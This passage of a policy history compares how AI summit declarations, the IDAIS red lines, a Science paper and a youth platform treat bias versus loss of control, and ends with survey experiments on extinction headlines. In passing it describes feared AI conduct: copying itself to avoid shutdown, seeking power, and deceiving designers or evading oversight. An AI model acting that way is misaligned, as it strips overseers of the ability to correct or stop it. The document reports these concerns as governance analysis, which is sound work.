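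"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" begins with large-scale social harms, warning that advanced AI could deepen injustice and weaken people's shared understanding of reality. It then covers malicious uses, including terrorism and automated warfare, and ends with an irreversible loss of human control. As in the paperclip story, this last danger comes from a system with undesirable goals, which might win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across the world's servers to avoid being shut down.

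Baum had also put the existential threat last when he rewrote Crawford's paragraph in 2018, but he gave it half a hedged sentence. Bengio and his coauthors explain loss of control at greater length than the harms before it, so the familiar harms lead up to the unfamiliar one. Their paper mentions injustice early, but as something that future systems could make worse, and it is not about the people whom a program has already refused a loan or a hospital referral.

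Their best-known demand is that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In the same month, October 2023, six of the coauthors (Bengio, Yao, Hadfield, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang) signed a statement on extreme risk that made almost the same demand, asking AI developers for a third, but for "AI safety" alone.

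Under that wording, a company could spend its third entirely on filtering hate speech, or entirely on misalignment, and claim to have complied. Like Stix and Maas's kind of agreement, it doesn't settle how to divide the money. The coauthors' research agenda includes both ways to reduce bias and ways to oversee systems more capable than people. But their proposals for governments, such as registering frontier systems and requiring developers to show that their plans are safe, follow the safety community's concerns much more closely.

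The paper also brought together a narrower group than its range of subjects suggests. Many of the coauthors had already warned publicly about extreme risks, and none of the researchers who wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was a coauthor. The paper shows that people worried about loss of control can readily describe social harms, but it doesn't show whether people who study those harms would accept the rest of the argument.

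### Bias and loss of control under one heading

The scientific report that governments had supported at Bletchley is an inventory, and it arranges its contents in an unusual way. Bengio's team published an interim version shortly before the Seoul summit, where the ministers took note of it and looked forward to the final one. The first full edition, now under the name *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025. The writers sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

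- malicious use, in which somebody employs AI to do harm, for example with fake content, cyberattacks or biological weapons;
- malfunctions, in which a system causes harm that nobody intended, through unreliable answers, bias or loss of control;
- systemic risks, which come from the wide use of AI across society, such as job losses, damage to privacy and dependence on a few companies.

Most drafters had put bias with the present harms and loss of control with the speculative ones. This report groups both as malfunctions because its writers sorted risks by how they arise, not by how large or distant the harm is. Brauner and Chan had made the underlying point in 2023, when they traced the mistreatment of Black patients to a wrongly specified goal. The grouping also fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument for defining "safety" broadly, since a government that consults the report about one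 malfunction will find the other beside it.

The report classes both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, which doesn't help a ministry with money for only one project choose between them. It summarizes evidence and leaves policy to governments, so it doesn't call for action on either. It also records that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Joint statements usually hide that disagreement or take a side, but a long report has room to describe it, and contributors can endorse the description without giving up their own estimates.

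The report covers only general-purpose AI, so it leaves out systems such as a simple scoring program at a welfare office. The Bletchley signers had also left out such systems by emphasizing frontier AI.

Some people credited in the 2026 edition have a background in work on present harms. Alondra Nelson, whose working group called both present harms and future hazards urgent in 2023, appears in the same list as Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, who have long spoken about loss of control. So does Marietje Schaake, who signed the civil society communiqué at Bletchley. Contributing did not oblige them to endorse every finding, but it means they thought a shared account of the evidence was worth their time.

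### The International Dialogues: what a narrow text can specify

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) show how precise scientists can be when they leave out most present harms. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, the former president of Baidu, convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The organizers have since held dialogues in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. Each dialogue ended with a statement by Chinese and Western participants.

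The Ditchley text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Its 19 signers mentioned one present harm, the "compelling misinformation" that frontier systems produce, but treated it as a step toward weapons of mass destruction and systems that escape human control. They wanted governments to require registration for every model above a certain capability, including copies of open-source models. They also wanted red lines that no AI system may cross, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one. The text ends with the demand for a third of research spending.

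Five months later in Beijing, the participants wrote the red lines down. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- None should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
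- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Three of the five limits concern misalignment. The limit on deception protects the other four, because a test for self-copying is useless if the system can hide that ability. The signers also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems will stay within the limits. "Unduly" is still open to interpretation, and a regulator would need a figure for "serious financial losses". But an engineer could start designing tests from this list, which was not possible with the Bletchley Declaration.

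The participants presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day, and the officials responded enthusiastically, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Two months later, ministers meeting in Seoul issued a statement, which the Chinese government did not sign. It described many of the same ways a model might evade oversight, including deception and self-copying. The scientists may have influenced the ministers, or both may have drawn on the same research.

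Later statements gave more detail on procedure and were sometimes vaguer about other things. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, called for a "safety case" before the release of any model above a set capability. Safety cases, which other industries with dangerous products already use, are quantitative arguments that would convince the scientific community that a design is safe. The statement also proposed ways for countries to check each other's claims about their AI, and an international body to coordinate emergency plans. It described the danger itself in only a sentence or two and referred readers to the Beijing list. It also replaced the earlier request for one-third of research budgets with a "significant fraction".

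The July 2025 statement from Shanghai focused on AI that deceives people. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), earlier statements had placed the risks mostly in the future, whereas the Shanghai signers wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control. This change matters for joint statements because it weakens the usual division of AI's dangers into documented and speculative ones. Some models already deceive their testers, though the catastrophe this might lead to is still speculative.

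The London declaration turned to misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarizes a warning that, within a year, people with little technical skill will be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. Biological misuse comes next, and loss of control appears as one of the broader challenges ahead. Misalignment moved to the end of the list because another extreme risk was expected sooner, not because anyone had put bias or privacy on the agenda.

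The signers came from both China and the West. The lists IDAIS has published include Hinton (from Beijing onward), the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying, and executives or researchers from ByteDance, Zhipu and Anthropic. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had long argued against dividing AI's critics into near-term and long-term camps, signed in Shanghai. But most participants were computer scientists or governance experts who already took extreme risk seriously, and the organizers chose whom to invite. The statements are therefore good evidence that Chinese and American scientists can agree on specific limits for AI, but little evidence of whether someone who studies discrimination would accept the same limits.

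Zhipu's record also shows that a precise text does not guarantee follow-through. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and the company joined the Seoul commitments in May. It still had no safety framework when METR compiled its later list.

### "AI 2030": a youth platform with both lists

Encode Justice, an organization of about a thousand activists under 25, had already published a letter on "both present harms and emerging threats" with the Future of Life Institute in October 2023. According to the institute's *Long view leadership on existential threats*, the letter asked for three American policies and drew 318 signatures. In May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, Encode Justice published a much longer platform, *AI 2030*. In it, Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), who were between 19 and 22 years old, addressed 22 demands to governments and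 companies for the rest of the decade.

The platform opens with bias, elections and jobs, and its first nine demands deal with trust. Companies should label AI output, tell users when they are talking to a machine, and take responsibility for deepfakes if their precautions are easy to get around. Four demands concern rights, including public impact assessments, independent audits for unequal treatment and a way to seek redress in court or from a public agency. The platform also calls for retraining for workers and a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Most of this overlaps with the concerns of the campaigners who had called Bletchley a missed opportunity.

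The section on international cooperation contains the demands that matter most to the safety community. Revanur and her coauthors want a global authority that sets safety standards, limits the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and tracks large amounts of computing power, with the means to enforce its rules. They also want a worldwide research institute, patterned on the physics laboratory CERN, to make models "more equitable, controllable, and understandable". They ask national governments to track the training of large models, require tests of the most advanced ones and hold negligent developers liable.

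These action clauses are stronger than anything the ministers signed in Seoul, but the explanation behind them is thin. The authors write that "rogue systems might be used to attack critical infrastructure", which leaves unclear whether the system or its user has gone rogue. They name alignment as a research priority without saying what could go wrong if researchers fail. Only three of the 22 demands directly concern loss of control. The platform explains in detail why deepfakes are dangerous, but not why a capable system might resist being shut down.

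The platform did bring people from both communities together. Bengio, Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, signed it, and so did Maya Wiley, who led a large American coalition of civil-rights groups. Margaret Mitchell's signature is the most informative, because in 2023 she had told Reuters that the pause letter put hypothetical dangers ahead of active harms. That makes her a "surprising validator" in Bristow and colleagues' sense. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, signed the platform and later the Venice statement. A forum post, *AI 2030 AI Policy Roadmap*, counted more than 300 signers about a day after the launch.

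A long platform makes each signature harder to interpret, because someone who likes the nineteen other demands may sign and overlook the three about loss of control. Mitchell did not have to say which demands persuaded her. But she chose to sign a document calling for a global body to limit dangerous capabilities, and the students had not asked her to agree that AI is close to human intelligence.

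### What a comparison of five texts can show

| Text | Present harms named | Account of loss of control | Firmest step | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Energy use; no bias, discrimination or disinformation | Specific: deception, self-copying, evading oversight | Develop proposals for thresholds | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Companies' Seoul commitments | Deepfakes, indirectly, through labels | None | Stop work on a model that cannot stay below the company's own thresholds | 16 companies, one of them Chinese |
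| *Science* paper | Injustice and damage to shared truth, mainly as future effects | Detailed | A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | 25 researchers, including several from China |
| Beijing red lines | None | Specific: self-copying, power seeking, deception | Registration of models, and proof from developers that they will not cross the lines | Chinese and Western scientists and executives |
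| "AI 2030" | Bias, deepfakes, surveillance, job loss | Brief and unclear | Global authority with powers of enforcement | Students, researchers from both communities, civil-rights leaders |

The table gives some support to the fear that covering more subjects makes a statement vaguer. The text that drew the widest range of people has one of the weakest accounts of loss of control, and the scientists in Beijing, who ignored present harms, could be exact. But the ministers in Seoul added two subjects to the Bletchley agenda and still wrote more precisely about misalignment than governments had before. The companies' text was narrower and did not mention misalignment. The number of subjects is evidently only one influence on precision. Drafters who want a particular company or country to sign may write more vaguely than students drafting a platform.

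Five texts are too few to separate these influences, especially when governments, companies, scientists and students wrote for different readers and had different things to lose. The table also includes only texts that people remember, so it leaves out any joint statements that organizers abandoned that year because nobody would sign.

Although these examples are few, Mitchell's signature on "AI 2030" is a counterexample to the claim that ethics researchers will refuse every text with a serious demand about frontier AI. Her record is also the closest thing here to an experiment, since she rejected the pause letter in March 2023 and signed "AI 2030" in May 2024, but the two texts differed in several ways. "AI 2030" covered the harms she works on and left out the pause letter's mention of digital minds. It also came from students, whereas the institute behind the pause letter counted Musk's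 foundation among its major donors.

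## 2025 and February 2026: the Paris and New Delhi summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready before the next summit. France hosted that summit in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, with India as co-chair, and the governments' joint statement did not mention thresholds, loss of control or misalignment. A year later, in New Delhi, a much larger group of governments endorsed a declaration that did not mention human rights. The summit texts had dropped catastrophic risk first, then most of what remained about present harms, and focused instead on growth, access to AI and voluntary projects.

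### The Paris statement beside the Bletchley Declaration

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is about 790 words long, roughly 30 percent shorter than the Bletchley Declaration. The signers list six priorities: access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and cooperation between governments.

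The signers are mostly concerned with inequality between countries. They stress the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities" and want to help developing countries build AI capacity. Nine countries, including Kenya, Germany, Chile and India, launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support projects in areas such as data, model development and auditing. This is the firmest step in the statement because the founders had already taken it. The signers say much less about inequality within countries. They call for "a global reflection" on subjects including human rights, gender equality and consumer protection, but do not mention bias, discrimination or privacy. At Bletchley, governments had at least named bias and privacy among the issues that needed addressing.

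The signers mainly promise to learn more about AI's effects on work and energy use. They want a network of observatories to study jobs, and they welcome an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They say this is the first time a summit has discussed energy, though the ministers in Seoul had already asked companies to consider their energy use. An observatory can show that data centers are straining a power grid, but others have to act on the finding.

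The paragraph on "Trust and Safety" has 69 words, about 9 percent of the Paris statement and roughly the share that present harms received at Bletchley. In one of its three sentences, the signers "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They then promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". The word "risks" occurs nowhere else in the statement, so disinformation, which the Bletchley signers had placed among both present harms and frontier risks, is the only danger that the Paris signers described as a risk.

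The drafters had settled this wording before the leaders arrived. The week before the summit, Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, printed a full draft dated January 30 in its article *Leaked*. The body of the final text differs only in giving the number of participating countries as "over 100" instead of "XX". The final version also has three footnotes that the published draft lacks, one of which limits the statement to civil uses of AI. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

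The omission reflected the organizers' opinions. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for President Emmanuel Macron, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was no evidence. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, published about a week before the summit, presented evidence on these risks.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

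The signatory list names 57 states, one of them twice. News reports gave 60 or 61 because they also counted international bodies. Of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed, including China. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, pointed out that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines were missing along with the United States and Britain. Eight research institutes, companies and advocacy groups also signed, including the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the European consumer organization BEUC. None of the eight works mainly on extreme risks.

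According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Britain signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, and Downing Street denied that Britain was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was difficult to find anything in the statement that the government could disagree with. Five months later Twycross (2025), a British minister answering a question from the House of Lords, repeated the government's explanation almost word for word.

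Britain's complaint about national security is credible, since the Paris statement did not cover weapons or cyberattacks, but its complaint about clarity is less convincing, because Britain itself had written the vague Bletchley Declaration. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green argue that Britain refused to sign because it wanted to stay close to the United States and had long preferred lighter regulation than the European Union's.

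The American government did not say exactly why it refused to sign. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. According to *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025), he said he had not come to discuss AI safety, adding, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity."

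If the reports are right, Britain wanted more on the dangers that the AI safety community worries about, while the United States wanted less of the language that the AI ethics community tends to favor. Restoring the Bletchley paragraph on frontier AI might have won over the British but would not have satisfied the Americans.

Vance also repeated the 2023 critics' suspicion that AI companies gain from warnings of catastrophe, but he argued for fewer rules, while they had wanted stricter ones. He said large companies often call for safety rules because they keep out competitors, so officials should ask whom the rules help. Tasioulas and his colleagues think this is a fair question but doubt that the Trump administration would use antitrust law to limit those companies' power.

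### A "missed opportunity" for opposite reasons

Experts on present harms and experts on catastrophic risk were both disappointed. *Devoid of any meaning* (Davies, 2025) collected reactions at the summit for Euronews. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute in London, said the statement did not adequately address real-world harms. He also wanted more about fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and about those countries' access to computing power. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that so many governments can usually agree only on platitudes, and that on fundamental rights they had "just committed to talking more".

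In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, the directors of AlgorithmWatch, were more worried about what governments were promoting. They took the summit's many announcements to mean that the world needs more and bigger AI, billions more euros to build it, and looser rules. They rejected the new Coalition for Sustainable AI because it had no enforceable obligations. They also asked who would gain from ever larger models that use huge amounts of water and energy and depend on workers in insecure jobs.

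The safety community made different complaints. Yoshua Bengio wrote that science shows major risks on a timescale that requires leaders to take them far more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the statement weak, and his institute had urged countries not to sign it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the most detailed criticism in a statement the company published. He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030 at the latest. He warned that AI could help terrorists, and that systems could deceive their users and pursue unintended goals. He wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans, and to use outside evaluators to measure dangerous capabilities.

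Amodei and AlgorithmWatch both wanted some form of government enforcement, but they would have had difficulty writing a joint letter. Amodei's first request was that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, while Müller and Spielkamp opposed a contest to build larger models, whoever won it. Some of their other concerns were closer. Amodei asked governments to monitor AI's effects on employment, a task similar to that of the observatories in the Paris statement, and eventually to share AI's economic benefits more widely.

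Some observers praised parts of the summit. Galissaire looked forward to the energy observatory, and Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Transformer that it was an important step. Müller and Spielkamp welcomed Current AI, a new initiative meant to make AI serve society. Rebecca Finlay, who leads the Partnership on AI, one of the eight private signers, told Axios that the right people were having the right conversations even if the official results were thin. CSIS counted around 100 side events, some of them about loss of human control. Many companies had by then written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented one at the event.

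Tasioulas and his colleagues, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, welcomed the move away from "rhetoric" about existential threats and toward human rights and the future of work. They were disappointed that the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

Paris is a useful test of the distraction argument because the host government stopped talking about extinction, as the argument's supporters had asked. Present harms did not receive the attention this freed. The statement left out bias and offered workers a study of their situation. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and told the audience that France had plenty of electricity for it, saying "plug, baby, plug". One summit, whose host had his own reasons to court investors, cannot disprove the argument. But it suggests that a focus on growth can draw attention away from present harms even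 without talk of catastrophe.

### Britain's safety institute drops bias

On February 14, three days after the Paris summit ended, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Institute would study AI's use in cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse and the making of chemical and biological weapons. The release also quotes Kyle saying the Institute's work "won't change".

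These two claims are consistent only if the Institute had never worked much on bias, as Kyle told Parliament. In a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he said the new name reflected the priorities that the team had "always focussed on". He was partly right, since the government had founded the Institute mainly because of extreme risks. But bias had been part of its original task, and The Independent noted that its remit still covered AI's wider effects on society when Kyle spoke.

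In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department would address bias through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports efforts to develop solutions to discrimination, and assurance, meaning ways to check that organizations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Neither is the same as having government scientists examine the largest developers' models for bias.

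Kyle kept loss of control on the agenda. He cited Bengio's scientific report and wrote that the government must consider the possibility of risks "from the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them. He also kept the present harms that involve a criminal. A new criminal misuse team, working with Britain's interior ministry, would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The government dropped harms that usually have no culprit, such as a model's bias against a group of job applicants.

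Campaigners objected at once. Birtwistle told The Independent that he was worried (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*), and the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" and a downgrade, according to UKTN (2025). Fifteen months after Bletchley, Britain's main AI research body had officially stopped focusing on bias, the harm that ethics researchers had documented best. The Institute still studied some of AI's social effects, and later worked on sycophancy.

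### The New Delhi Declaration

India organized its AI Impact Summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. Participants met on February 19, 2026, and India's government released their declaration two days later.

The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk", "harm", "safety", "bias", "privacy", "discrimination", "fairness" or "rights", and it does not mention loss of control or misalignment. In the closest passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognize the importance of secure systems, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies that allow innovation. The declaration does not define "security aspects", which could mean model theft, terrorists' use of a model, or a system that its operators can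 no longer stop.

Work and energy still appear, but as development goals. The governments want people to learn new skills for an AI economy, and they stress the need for energy-efficient systems. They do not mention that AI could eliminate some jobs or make others worse.

The governments use "voluntary" ten times. Six times they "take note" of something, a diplomatic way to mention a project without endorsing it. The projects include a charter for spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of technical tools and tests. Governments that signed don't have to use any of them. The Trusted AI Commons could serve both communities if its contributors add tests for discrimination and for deceptive behavior, but the governments did not ask for either.

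Negotiators had again finished the text early. A draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which officials circulated to European delegations on February 10, differs from the final version only in spelling, grammar and punctuation, a blank for the number of countries, and the heading above the list of endorsers. The draft was marked "revised", so governments may have argued over earlier versions. The Indian government said it delayed the declaration by a day to collect as many signatures as possible, and the wording did not change during the delay.

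Sources give between 86 and 91 endorsers, mainly because they counted on different days and counted different things. The Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports a first total of 88 on February 21, made up of 86 countries and two international organizations. The two organizations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Bangladesh became the 89th endorser the next day, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By February 24, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That makes 89 countries and two organizations. The list has probably grown since. India's Ministry of External Affairs page (2026) lists Saudi Arabia as number 70, three places lower than on the list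 of 89, so the total there should be at least 92.

The United States and Britain both signed this time, as did China, Russia and Iran. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, who called the result "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature showed that the industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell was more positive, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and saying the most important thing was to have any at all. He said countries should turn them into binding law. Kak and Russell come from different communities, but both thought a voluntary text was not enough.

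Companies made separate promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes two. Participating companies will study how people use AI, to give governments evidence about jobs, skills and productivity. They will also help develop tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures. The language tests address a present harm, since a chatbot that gives worse medical information in some languages than in English puts some patients at a disadvantage. The tests could also help with safety if they show that a model's safeguards fail in some languages. But the companies set no thresholds and did not repeat the Seoul promise to stop developing a model whose risks they cannot reduce.

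### The four summit texts compared

The table applies the five questions posed at the start to each summit's main text. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement, which had more signers than the leaders' declaration.

| Text | Present harms named | Loss of control or misalignment named | What the action clauses cover | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | Yes, briefly, with "catastrophic" harm | Frontier AI: shared research and further summits | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A scientific report and a second summit |
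| Seoul, 2024 | Privacy and energy use, but not bias | Yes, in detail | Severe risks: work on proposals for thresholds | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No thresholds in the Paris statement |
| Paris, 2025 | Risks to information integrity; human rights in general; effects on jobs and energy to study | No | Access, energy and jobs: a platform and observatories | 57 states and several organizations, without the US and UK | A UN panel and dialogue on AI, which governments had already agreed to in 2024 |
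| New Delhi, 2026 | None | No | Neither concern: voluntary projects on access, skills and growth | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency by February 24, including the US, UK and China | A summit due in Geneva in 2027 |

Coverage of present harms and catastrophic risk declined unevenly. In Seoul, governments dropped bias but gave their best description of loss of control. Human rights were more prominent in Paris than in Seoul, so one concern did not simply replace the other. In New Delhi, governments addressed neither.

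### Why both concerns gave way

The host's aims explain the Paris text best. Macron changed the summit's name from "Safety" to "Action", wanted to attract investors, and put a skeptic about catastrophic risk in charge. The change of government in Washington cannot explain the omission. Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, ten days before the date on the leaked draft, and that draft was full of words his officials disliked, such as "inclusive" and "sustainable". If the French had been trying to please him, they would have removed those words too.

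The words "inclusive", "diversity", "sustainable" and "governance" are missing from the New Delhi declaration. Instead the governments write about "access", "energy efficiency" and "respecting national sovereignty". Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and his government signed the declaration the next day. This is good evidence that the text suited the new American policy, though it doesn't show that American negotiators asked for this wording. India had its own reasons to write about access and growth. Its government expects more than $200 billion in AI investment over two years, and the day before the declaration came out, it signed a bilateral agreement with the United States in which the two governments praised a business-friendly approach.

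Galissaire was offering wider membership as the explanation when she spoke of the smallest common denominator. Britain had limited its summit to about 100 people, while CSIS counted more than 1,000 in Paris, from over 100 countries, and more parties mean more possible objections. But 22 of the countries that signed in Paris had already accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, so they evidently did not object to it in principle, and nobody has reported that the new signers did. Wider membership may better explain the treatment of human rights in New Delhi. Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar, which had not signed in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi text, and their governments may not have welcomed a paragraph on rights. China, however, had twice signed texts that mentioned human rights.

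*The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, attributes the turn away from safety to the race between the United States and China. A month before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model that alarmed Western investors and governments. Competition makes governments reluctant to accept limits that their rivals might ignore, and makes hosts want headlines about data centers. But the two countries were already racing in 2023, when both signed the Bletchley declaration. Competition probably influenced the texts through the hosts' ambitions and American policy, so it is difficult to count as a separate cause. Four summits with no public record of the negotiations are too little evidence to separate these influences further.

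### A narrow summit or a broad one

In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that political attention might fade and the summits' focus might "drift" as other international meetings on AI multiplied. The memo came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its 30 authors, who include Bengio, researchers at Google DeepMind and Chinese specialists in AI governance, note that they do not all agree with every recommendation.

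The memo compares three possible scopes for the summits. A summit could deal only with the governance of advanced AI, the memo's term for what the Bletchley signers called frontier AI. That would allow quick progress on risk, as at Bletchley, but some governments would find it too negative. A summit could also cover the opportunities of advanced AI, such as faster scientific discovery, which would attract more countries without losing the focus. Seoul came close to this. Or it could add topics that don't depend on advanced AI, such as misinformation in general and the future of work, as France was about to do. The memo raises the concern that this widest scope would bring in many more technology companies and entangle the summits in disputes about issues like social media regulation.

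They proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the safety and governance of advanced AI. Members would qualify by criteria such as AI capabilities and regulatory experience, and the leading AI companies would attend as observers. They suggested 15 countries and the European Union as likely members, including China, India, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, with guests invited by the host. They recommended that governments wanting a political declaration concentrate on Track 1. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together to keep the agenda from changing with each host, and officials would meet between summits to check on earlier promises.

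The proposal might have saved the Seoul thresholds, because somebody would have had to report on them in Paris. It would do less for people harmed by existing systems. Track 2 is mainly about AI's benefits, although it also covers "broader implications for society", and the proposal leaves subjects such as general misinformation largely to the United Nations, the G7 and other bodies. The British government proposed the same division of labor before Bletchley, with the same weakness.

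There is also a strong case for a broader summit, and the paper presents much of it. If every country can take part, the decisions carry weight everywhere, and poorer countries can explain how advanced AI might worsen existing inequalities. Leslie made a similar complaint in Paris. None of the suggested members of Track 1 is in Africa or Latin America, so a Kenyan or Brazilian minister could take part in discussions of AI's promise but be left out of decisions about its dangers, even though a loss of control would affect their countries too. The paper argues that a small group reaches agreements more easily and that countries with fewer resources already have a say in global institutions. It concedes that a separate track for advanced AI may divide the field artificially.

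The summits did drift, as they forecast, but the United Nations has complicated another part of their forecast by setting up its own dialogue on AI governance and appointing 40 experts to a scientific panel, which gives every country a forum for broad subjects. In July 2026 Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) published an update, also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, in which they again recommended two tracks and a more permanent secretariat. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits. Governments have instead named hosts through 2028, and each host, like France and India, will be largely free to choose the agenda.

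## 2025 and 2026: studies of whether the two concerns compete for attention

The Paris summit could not settle the distraction argument, because nobody knows what its hosts would have done in other circumstances. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested the argument more carefully. Some ran survey experiments or tried out campaign messages on the public. Others counted papers and coauthors to measure how much contact the AI ethics and AI safety communities have with each other.

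### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about the harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate dangers, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read no headlines. To keep the tone the same across subjects, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

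Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

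The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item after reading the extinction headlines. A dash means the researchers did not use that measure in that round.

| Item rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
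| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if all were false.

The extinction headlines made readers more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, but in May readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction argument predicts. This result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger June experiment did not replicate it. The June averages should be more reliable because participants rated every statement, whereas those in May rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome.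 Calculations from the published P values suggest that any average fall in June was less than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scales.

Even people who had just read about extinction considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. But participants thought both kinds would have about the same impact if they happened. Extinction would affect everybody, so this suggests that many people either did not take the statements literally or used the scale loosely.

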